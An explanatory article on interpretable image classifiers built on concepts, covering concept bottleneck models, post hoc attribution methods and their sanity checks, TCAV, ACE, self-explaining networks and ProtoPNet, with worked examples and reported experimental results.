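# Interpretable neural networks built on a learned set of discrete concepts

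## What concept-based networks are and how to read their explanations

A concept-based neural network is a classifier that first estimates which properties from a fixed list, called concepts, are present in the input, then computes the class from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be a yellow head, black wings and a red breast, and the classes are species. The design is now usually called a concept bottleneck model, after *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), because the final step receives information about the input only through a narrow layer of concepts.

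Koh and colleagues had in mind a radiologist who grades knee arthritis from x-rays with a network's help. She may want to know whether the network took the gap between the bones to be too narrow. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she may want to correct that one point and get a new grade. An ordinary network lets her do neither. The older remedy, the attribution map, is an overlay that scores each pixel or region by its contribution to one prediction. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) object in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that knowing where the evidence lies may not be enough to know what it is. For example, a bright patch over a bird's head could indicate a yellow head, a crest or a hooked beak.

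### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as three numbers per pixel. A stack of layers called the backbone turns these into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers called a feature vector at each position. ResNet-18, a common backbone, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds roughly to one patch of the photograph, although its vector also depends on the surrounding area.

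An ordinary classifier then averages the 49 vectors into one, and its last layer multiplies the result by a table of learned weights to get one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone can inspect the weights, but this doesn't help much, because the 512 numbers they multiply have no names, and nothing in ordinary training pushes any of them to represent a property a person would recognise.

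A concept-based network puts one more layer between the grid and the scores. Call the image x, the output of the new layer t and the class scores s. The layer has one unit per concept, so t is a short list of numbers, one for each. The last layer then computes

s = Wt

where W is a table with a row for every class and a column for every concept. The score of a class is the sum, over all concepts, of the class's weight for that concept times the amount of the concept in the image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, use exactly this formula. Koh and colleagues also use a single linear layer for birds, with 112 concepts and 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights. For x-rays they put a small nonlinear network in its place. A person can still change a concept there and watch the grade move, but there is no longer one number that gives the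 concept's weight.

The concept set is the finite list of concepts that a model uses for every input. A concept activation is one entry of t, the model's score for how strongly a concept is present in an image. A class weight is one entry of W. A concept map is an overlay that marks where in an image the model detected a concept.

The network of Wang and colleagues computes concept maps as part of its prediction. It gives each concept a value at every position of the grid, then sums those values and squashes the total to produce the concept's activation. Koh and colleagues' network doesn't compute such maps, so a researcher who wants one for its "black wings" unit has to run an attribution method on that unit, and any weakness of the method carries over to the map.

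### A worked example

For example, a model could use the three concepts from the opening to distinguish two invented species, A and B. Class A has weights (2, 1, −1) for yellow head, black wings and red breast, and class B has (−1, 1, 2). In one photograph, the model detects a yellow head and black wings but no red breast, so t = (1, 1, 0).

| Concept | Activation | Weight for A | Weight for B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
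|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow head | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Black wings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red breast | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 3 | 0 |

The model predicts A by a score of 3 to 0. Networks usually convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Here, that gives A a probability of about 95 per cent.

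If we switch yellow head off by hand and leave the other concepts unchanged, t = (0, 1, 0) and both classes score 1. Changing an activation and letting the model recompute is called an intervention, and this one shows that the yellow head was responsible for all of A's lead. The black wings added one point to each class, so they did nothing to separate the two, even though a list of "concepts found" would include them alongside the yellow head. The missing red breast mattered more than its row of zeros suggests, because switching it on in the original image would tie the classes at 2.

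Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a real photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird. Their model had learned one concept that covers the yellow head and another that covers the feet. They retrieved the eight images whose activations best matched those of the photograph, first with every concept in place and then with one switched off. Without the head concept, more of the eight were black-headed birds. Without the feet concept, the eight images stayed the same, since nearly all the birds have visible feet. The test measured similarity between images, not class scores, so it shows what the activations encode but only indirectly what determines the predicted species.

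An intervention can also correct a mistake. In an example from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), the model misses a bird's striped chest. The user switches "striped chest" on, and the predicted species changes to the right one.

### One image and the whole dataset

The activations (1, 1, 0) and the concept maps are specific to one photograph, while the trained model's weights are the same for every photograph. Poeta and colleagues use the standard terms "local" for an explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an account of the model's overall behaviour. The two columns of contributions in the table are local, but computing them requires both the photograph's activations and the model's weights. For example, knowing that the photograph shows a yellow head doesn't explain anything about species A without the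 corresponding weight of 2.

The weights summarize what the model learned from its training data. Wang and colleagues read a positive weight as a sign that the concept and class occur together in the dataset, and a negative weight as a sign that they rarely do. This interpretation is rough, as they acknowledge, because a weight's sign can change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding 1 to the yellow-head weight of both classes changes B's weight from −1 to 0, but it raises both scores equally whenever a yellow head is present, so every softmax probability stays the same. The difference between two classes' weights is therefore safer to interpret than the sign of either. Correlated concepts are also hard to interpret, because if yellow heads and black wings always appeared together in training, the data could not determine how to divide the credit between them.

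The weights also do not describe causes in nature. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may correlate so strongly with arthritis that giving it a large weight improves the model's predictions, but causing swelling in a healthy patient would not give her arthritis. An intervention changes only the value the model uses for swelling, not the knee itself.

### Where the concepts come from

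The bird example started with named concepts. Real models get their concepts in two main ways. Koh and colleagues use images that people have labelled with both the class and each concept, and a penalty trains each unit to match its concept label. Wang and colleagues' model receives only class labels and has to find a useful set of concepts during training. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes a medical classifier that also learns its concepts without annotation, and sums their contributions so that each concept's share of a class score is explicit. In some intermediate approaches, a pretrained model of images and text supplies the concept names.

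*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) treats the choice between annotated and learned concepts as a trade-off between control and cost. Annotation is expensive and limits a model to the properties people thought to list. Learned concepts need no annotation, but they have no names. To name "Concept 1" "yellow head", a person has to look at the images where its activation is highest and at the maps on those images, and two people may disagree on the name.

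Sinha and Zhang also call models with learned concepts less reliable overall, because nobody controls what the concepts are. That seems to overestimate how much control annotation provides. A label specifies the answer for an image, such as "yellow head: yes", but not which pixels the network should use to reach it.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

Papers in this field often describe their concepts as discrete, and the word can mean three things that do not depend on one another.

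"Discrete" can mean that the concept set is a finite list. The bird model has three concepts and cannot use a fourth for any photograph.

"Discrete" can mean that an activation is either 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard model as one whose final layer accepts only binary concepts when in use, and a soft model as one whose final layer accepts probabilities. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025), hard activations usually come from a threshold at 0.5, and soft ones from a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the yellow head in the example gets 0.6, a hard model rounds it up to 1 and the scores are 3 and 0 as before. A soft model keeps the 0.6 and computes scores of 2.2 and 0.4, which reflect the uncertainty about the head. Wang and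 colleagues use continuous activations but add a training penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1.

It can also refer to a codebook, a learned list of vectors. Here the feature vectors in the grid become discrete. *ProtoQuant* (2026) assigns the vector at each grid position to the codebook entry that points in the most similar direction, which turns a photograph into a grid of entry numbers. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) uses a finer scheme. After finding the nearest entry, the model subtracts it from the patch's vector and matches the remainder against another codebook, repeating this until each patch has four entry numbers. *Codebook Features* (2023) applies the method to a language model, replacing the activations of a hidden layer with a combination of a few entries.

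A codebook entry describes one position in an image, whereas a concept activation describes the whole image, so a classifier built on a codebook needs a rule for turning entries into activations. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model has no codebook and passes continuous values to its final layer, so it is discrete only in that its list of concepts is finite.

### The bird dataset

Much of the evidence about these models comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, who describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 species from Flickr. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked 15 body parts in each picture and answered 28 questions about the bird's appearance, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes (belly colour, for example, has 15 options). The attributes come from an online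 tool for identifying birds. Wah and colleagues warned that such labels are more subjective and prone to error than species names.

Koh and colleagues found them noisy enough to need cleaning. They kept 112 attributes and settled each by majority vote within a species: if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, then all crows have black wings. This removes mistakes, but the labels now describe species and not photographs. A crow whose wings are behind a branch still counts as black-winged. A network could therefore do very well on the concept labels by identifying the species from any cue at all, the background included, and giving out that species' standard list of attributes. High concept accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that the wing unit responds to wings. (Koh and colleagues' x-ray labels don't have this problem, since two knees with the same grade can have different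 concept labels.)

Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection used to pretrain many backbones. A backbone may therefore have already been trained on some of the images used to test it.

### What could be wrong with a readable explanation

The arithmetic of s = Wt is correct, but the concept names attached to it may not be, and high accuracy doesn't show that they are. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) examined ten concept-based models, five with annotated concepts and five without. Among those with annotated concepts, they found that a model can predict both concepts and classes accurately even when its concept maps fall in the wrong place and its activations carry more information than they should.

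In any given model, a concept may not mean what it seems to mean. If the "yellow head" unit responds to the reeds behind the bird, the arithmetic in the worked example's table is still correct, but the explanation is false. Grounding is the match between a concept and the part of the input that shows it. For annotated concepts, Alshami and colleagues measure grounding partly by the share of a concept map's positive values that lies inside the region people have marked for that concept.

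The final layer receives only t, but its prediction can still depend on more than the concepts, because the numbers in t can carry information that their labels don't describe. If a soft model gives 0.9 to the yellow heads of one species and 0.7 to those of another, both values mean "yellow head", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. It also undermines interventions, since a user who replaces the value with 1 removes information that the final layer was using.

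Even a concept that is well grounded and free of leakage may not help people make decisions. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people, who either classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate or identified which of two sparrow species a bird belonged to. Concepts improved people's accuracy only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people changed them. On the emails, people who saw the concepts did no better overall than people who saw only the predicted label.

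## Attribution maps and concept vectors for trained networks, 2013–2019

In the 2010s, researchers who wanted to explain an image classifier usually started from a trained network. Their methods are called post hoc because they leave the network's design and weights unchanged. Most of these methods produced attribution maps, and the weaknesses of those maps became a large part of the case for working with concepts.

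### The gradient as an explanation

In a linear classifier, the weight on a pixel gives its effect on the class score. A deep network has no such weights, but its score changes almost linearly when the image changes only slightly, so the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, called the gradient, can serve as the weight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used these gradients to make a map of the image. One backward pass through the network gives a gradient for the red, green and blue value of every pixel, and the map shows the largest of the three magnitudes. A small change of colour at a bright pixel would change the score a lot. The map drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether a bright pixel counts for or against the class.

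Simonyan and colleagues used these saliency maps to locate objects. Their entry in a 2013 localisation contest, which was not trained on object positions, had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winner was trained on object positions and had an error rate of 29.9 per cent. The maps therefore carry information about where an object is, but not about which of its properties the network used.

### Grad-CAM

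Pixel gradients look sharp, but the maps for two classes in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, can be nearly identical. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues raised this objection in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and their own method works on the coarse grid of feature vectors near the end of the network. Write A_k for the values of feature k across the grid and s_c for the score of class c. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per feature:

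α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

This is the average slope of the class score over the Z positions of the grid. The method then adds up the weighted features at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Negative totals probably belong to other classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, the maps sometimes covered more than the object. In a network that averages its grid and then applies one linear layer, α_k equals the last layer's weight up to a constant factor.

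Summing over k hides which features contributed at each location. If feature 40 adds 3 at the bird's head and feature 212 adds 1, the map shows 4 there, as it would for any other features with the same total. A concept-based network keeps such terms separate and tries to make each one nameable.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation to show finer detail than the map's coarse grid allows. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each step back through the network. The combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, picks out details such as a tiger cat's stripes.

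### Contributions that add up

The plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

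Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for images is often all black. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

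Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing out the gains of a cooperative game, are also complete. A feature's value is the average change in the score when that feature joins the ones already known, over every order in which the features could join:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without i, and f(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the effects add up to the score, absent features get zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. The number of sets doubles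 with each added feature, so in practice SHAP has to approximate the values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ sets the minimum all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues thought a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Uniqueness theorems don't settle the choice either, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, every proof that singles out integrated gradients first fixes the class of methods and the path.

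### Randomising the network

If an attribution map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, block by block from the top down, in 17 steps, and compared the new map with the original at each step.

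The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost as soon as the top layers changed. A person looking at the map would have noticed little difference, but a rank correlation that took account of signs dropped to zero.

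In a second test they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, reaching above 95 per cent accuracy on the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. Integrated gradients keeps the outline for a simpler reason. Its formula multiplies by the input, which contains the bird.

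*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the choice of task confounds the test. It uses images with more than one object, and trains one network to classify them by the digit and another by the shape. The maps then highlight the object that determines the label, and they look different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test as well as the plain gradient does. This weakens the general conclusion against guided backpropagation, but someone with a new network still can't know in advance whether the map will depend on the model for their task. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mislead.

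### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what a user can infer from an attribution. A user might want to know, for example, whether the score would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly. The feature might be a loan applicant's income, or a pixel in an x-ray watermark that the model should ignore.

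The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM has no baseline and its values don't add up to a score difference.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around the input, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero, easily meet the second assumption.

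An example with one feature shows why the result holds. As the feature goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output between the baseline and the input, so it is 1 for both models, even though A is rising near the input and B is falling. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

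The formal result applies to any rule that uses only the attribution to decide which of two such behaviours a model has. If the rule recognises the first behaviour with probability at least p, whatever the model, it can guarantee recognising the second with probability at most 1 − p, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and trained networks might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared attributions with the effect of varying one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result calls for some caution because the features were single pixels, while people read attribution maps by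 region.

The same paper describes several questions that can still be answered. The plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to very small changes. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. A user who can state the question precisely can also answer it by running the model many times. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten watermark pixels matter, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent of real effects detected.

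### Attribution research in 2025 and 2026

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation, such as an attribution, as informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative once the user knows that its slopes and curvature are low enough. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but becomes informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow enough. The proofs concern tabular data, and whether they extend to images is an open question.

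Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent inputs suits the last layer of a concept-based network. Under it, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the input and its average. If the class weight for "yellow head" is 2, its activation is 1 and its average activation is 0.5, its Shapley value is 1. The calculation needs no approximation because the layer has no nonlinearity. But this holds only from the concepts onward. A deep network still computes "yellow head" from the pixels, and the problems described above apply to that network.

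Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* constructs models in which SHAP assigns a score of zero to the only feature that matters. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, because equally good models may rely on different ones. It proposes averaging over an ensemble of models. *Feature salience* compares networks trained on images where a watermark is tied to the label, balanced across labels or absent, and concludes that attributions depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

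Practitioners still use attribution maps for limited purposes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but describes it as insufficient on its own for explaining a network's internal computation.

### TCAV: a direction for a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues explained networks using concepts instead of individual input features. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets a user test whether a named concept, such as stripes, matters to a class, such as zebra, without retraining the network.

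The user collects pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers at some chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of lists, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector v. (Despite the name, it is a direction inside the network and not a concept activation.) For each zebra photograph x, the method computes how the zebra score h would change with a tiny step in that direction:

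S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the photograph's list of numbers at the layer. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a spurious link between dots and zebras. The links that survived included one between red and fire engines and an undesirable one between "female" and aprons. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV found that a type of aneurysm was relevant to the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network did often grade mild cases too high.

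The TCAV paper describes a test of the method against a known answer. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and the proportion of wrong captions varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions then showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched these results, while people who saw attribution maps for two of the networks correctly identified which mattered more only 52 per cent of the time.

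Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that a concept may not lie along a straight direction. They also object that a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, a weakness shared by saliency maps. Finally, they note that the score can't distinguish a necessary concept from a sufficient one. A high score for lab coats doesn't show whether every image the network classifies as "doctor" contains a lab coat, or whether the network classifies every person in a lab coat as a doctor.

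### ACE: finding the concepts automatically

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues removed this limit in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Their algorithm, ACE, takes about 50 images of one class and segments each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It resizes every piece to the network's input size, passes it through the network and clusters pieces with similar internal representations. It then drops outliers, treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

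The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants asked to spot the odd one out among six pieces succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the concepts, with 56 per cent on average choosing the most common word or a synonym.

Ghorbani and colleagues also checked that the concepts mattered to the network, an Inception-V3. Removing the five top-ranked concepts from images made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball as the most important concept, and 48 of 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. For 20 of the 100 classes, pieces of the top four concepts scattered over a blank image, without their original arrangement, were enough for the network to give the correct label more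 than 80 per cent of the time.

### The prediction does not pass through the concept

TCAV and ACE both describe a link between a concept and a class over many images. Neither changes how the network reaches its prediction, and the link can be real even when most of the class score comes from elsewhere. Suppose a layer has two numbers, a₁ for stripes and a₂ for grassland, and the zebra score is 0.01a₁ + 10a₂. A step towards stripes raises the zebra score for every photograph, and TCAV counts only the sign of the change, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1, the maximum. Yet if both numbers are 1, stripes supply about a thousandth of the zebra score.

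ACE's removal experiment tests the network's behaviour more directly, because it alters the image and checks whether the predicted label changes. But ACE still assembles its list of concepts outside the network, separately for each class. The network has no layer made up only of these concepts, and no weights that combine them into a score.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) combined concepts with attribution maps for single predictions. The method traces a score back through selected internal channels, such as those identified with "snout", "eye" or "fur", and produces a separate map and contribution for each. These show which concepts contributed to the prediction and where in the input they did so, provided the channels encode the concepts they are named after. The network can also use every other channel, so a user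 who corrects the "snout" channel by hand cannot be sure that the prediction will change accordingly.

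## The first networks with concepts built in, 2018–2020

Unlike the post hoc methods, three designs from 2018 to 2020 compute the class score from the concept activations. The first two learn their concepts during training, and the third takes them from human annotations.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, where each input has one coefficient and anyone can see what it adds to the result. They kept the form of the sum and replaced its parts. A small network h computes concept activations from the image, and these take the place of the inputs. A second network θ, usually larger, also receives the image and computes the coefficients. The score is

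f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

where h_i(x) is the activation of concept i and θ_i(x), its relevance, is how much the concept counts in this particular image. With several classes, θ produces one relevance for each pair of concept and class.

Nobody labels the concepts. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the concept activations alone, and a reconstruction loss penalises the difference between the image x and the copy x̂, so the activations have to preserve information about the image. A sparsity penalty limits how many concepts each image uses. To show what a concept means, the method displays the training images that activate it most. The full training objective is

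L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

The first term is the classification loss and the last is the reconstruction loss. The middle term enforces stability, and the design depends on it. Suppose that h has a single concept whose activation is always 1. The score is then just θ₁(x), an ordinary deep network multiplied by a meaningless concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that relevances change only as fast as the concepts do. Around every input x₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

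‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

With a constant concept, the right-hand side is zero, so the relevance has to stay constant as well and the trick no longer works. This condition is hard to impose directly, so training uses a substitute:

L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

J_h(x) is the table of each concept's slope with respect to each pixel. The product θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) is the slope the score would have if the relevances were fixed. The penalty is zero when the score responds to small changes in the image exactly as a linear model on the concepts would. The penalty discourages deviations from this condition but doesn't rule them out, so a trained network may satisfy it only loosely.

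Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.11 per cent without the stability penalty to 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting. One model trained on digits learned a concept for diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and another for stylised 2s. The concepts learned from small colour photographs were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The model classified one deer as a ship, and its explanation attributed this to the blue background.

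Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added slight noise to an image of a digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the maps from post hoc methods changed visibly. On several datasets, their network's explanations were much more stable. The comparison somewhat favours their network, because they trained it for something close to this measure of stability.

A reader can inspect the concepts and each image's relevances. The model has no fixed table of class weights, because the relevances change from image to image. A yellow head could have a relevance of 2 for species A in one photograph and −1 in another, since the stability condition only applies to photographs that are close together. An average over the dataset might describe neither photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted this because a global version would have less capacity, and described their model as interpretable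 "locally" but "not globally". *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies the same sum of concepts times relevances outside image classification.

### ProtoPNet: comparing patches with examples

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a network whose class weights are the same for every image. Its concepts are prototypes, vectors that each represent one patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow.

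For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to the feature vector at each of the 49 positions in the backbone's grid and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, while a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The 49 similarities form the prototype's concept map, and the largest is the prototype's activation. A linear layer then computes the class scores from the activations. In a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a head prototype of that species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype.

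Training has three stages:

1. The backbone and the prototypes learn together while the last layer stays fixed. Each species has ten prototypes, with a weight of 1 for their own species and −0.5 for every other. Besides the classification loss, one term pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.
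2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from a training image of its species. The picture that a reader sees is then the source of the vector that the network uses.
3. Only the last layer learns, with a penalty that drives the negative weights towards zero. This discourages reasoning by elimination, in which a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't resemble another.

The second stage could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that it doesn't if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be at least 13.9 points, so the guarantee applies only to confident predictions.

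On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1 to 80.2 per cent across six backbones. It was between 3.5 points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but a reader would then have three sets of prototypes to check.

The class weights are fixed, but they are less informative than those in the three-concept bird example. The model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 concepts, and training discourages species from sharing them. If two species have yellow heads, the model needs a separate prototype for each, so a weight mostly shows which species a prototype was assigned to. Ji and colleagues list later versions that address this, including ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes, and ProtoPool, in which all classes share one pool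 of prototypes.

A pair of matching patches, like a bright patch on an attribution map, doesn't show which property the network matched on. The two patches may not even look alike, because the network compares internal vectors, not pictures. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise, and even JPEG compression artefacts, can make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading. ProtoPNet's arithmetic can be inspected, but it doesn't guarantee that "this looks like that" holds for a human viewer.

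### Concept bottleneck models and their ancestors

Neither design ensures that the concepts are ones a specialist would use. The older solution was to choose the concepts in advance. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used predicted attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) trace concept bottleneck models to this work. Ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate than attribute classifiers, which remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce, because a new class can reuse attributes learned from other classes.

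Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a recipe that works for almost any network: resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to match its annotation. The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g maps the image to concept activations and f maps those to the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and f to the annotated concepts and labels, separately. In use, f receives predicted concepts, which it has never encountered before.
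- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets g bend the concepts to suit the label. At λ = 0 the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

Classification models trained sequentially or jointly pass logits, the raw scores that a sigmoid would turn into probabilities, to f. Logits can take any value, which later complicates corrections by hand.

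### The knee and bird experiments

The x-ray data contain 36,369 knee images from 4,172 patients, and the label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists had assessed 18 concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training images. The 112 bird attributes are those that at least ten species had after the majority vote.

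The table shows their test errors. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a prediction error, in grade points for the label and in standard deviations for the knee concepts. The ordinary network has no concept units, so a probe (a linear classifier or regression) predicted the concepts from its internal layers.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird species, error | Bird concepts, error |
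|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Some of that advantage probably comes from the extra labels, since a network that learned the concepts as a side task, without predicting through them, also did better than the ordinary one, with an RMSE of 0.425. On the bird task, the network with the side task had the lowest error of all, 16.2 per cent. Among models trained on the same annotations, forcing the prediction through the concepts therefore raised the error by at least 3.7 percentage points.

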